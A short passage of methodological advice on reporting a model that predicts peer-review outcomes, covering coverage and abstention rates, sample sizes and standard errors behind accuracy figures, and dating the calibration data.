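Stating which outcome is being predicted makes it harder to mistake a forecast of rejection for a finding that the paper is wrong. Readers also need the coverage, which is the share of papers that get a verdict, to judge how unusual an abstention is. At 40% coverage, the model abstains on 60% of papers.

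The two accuracies should be reported with the number of papers behind each. The 80% for Accept verdicts is based on only 40 papers and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for Reject verdicts. The report should also date both the calibration and the papers used for it, because a system recalibrated last week on three-year-old decisions is still out of date.
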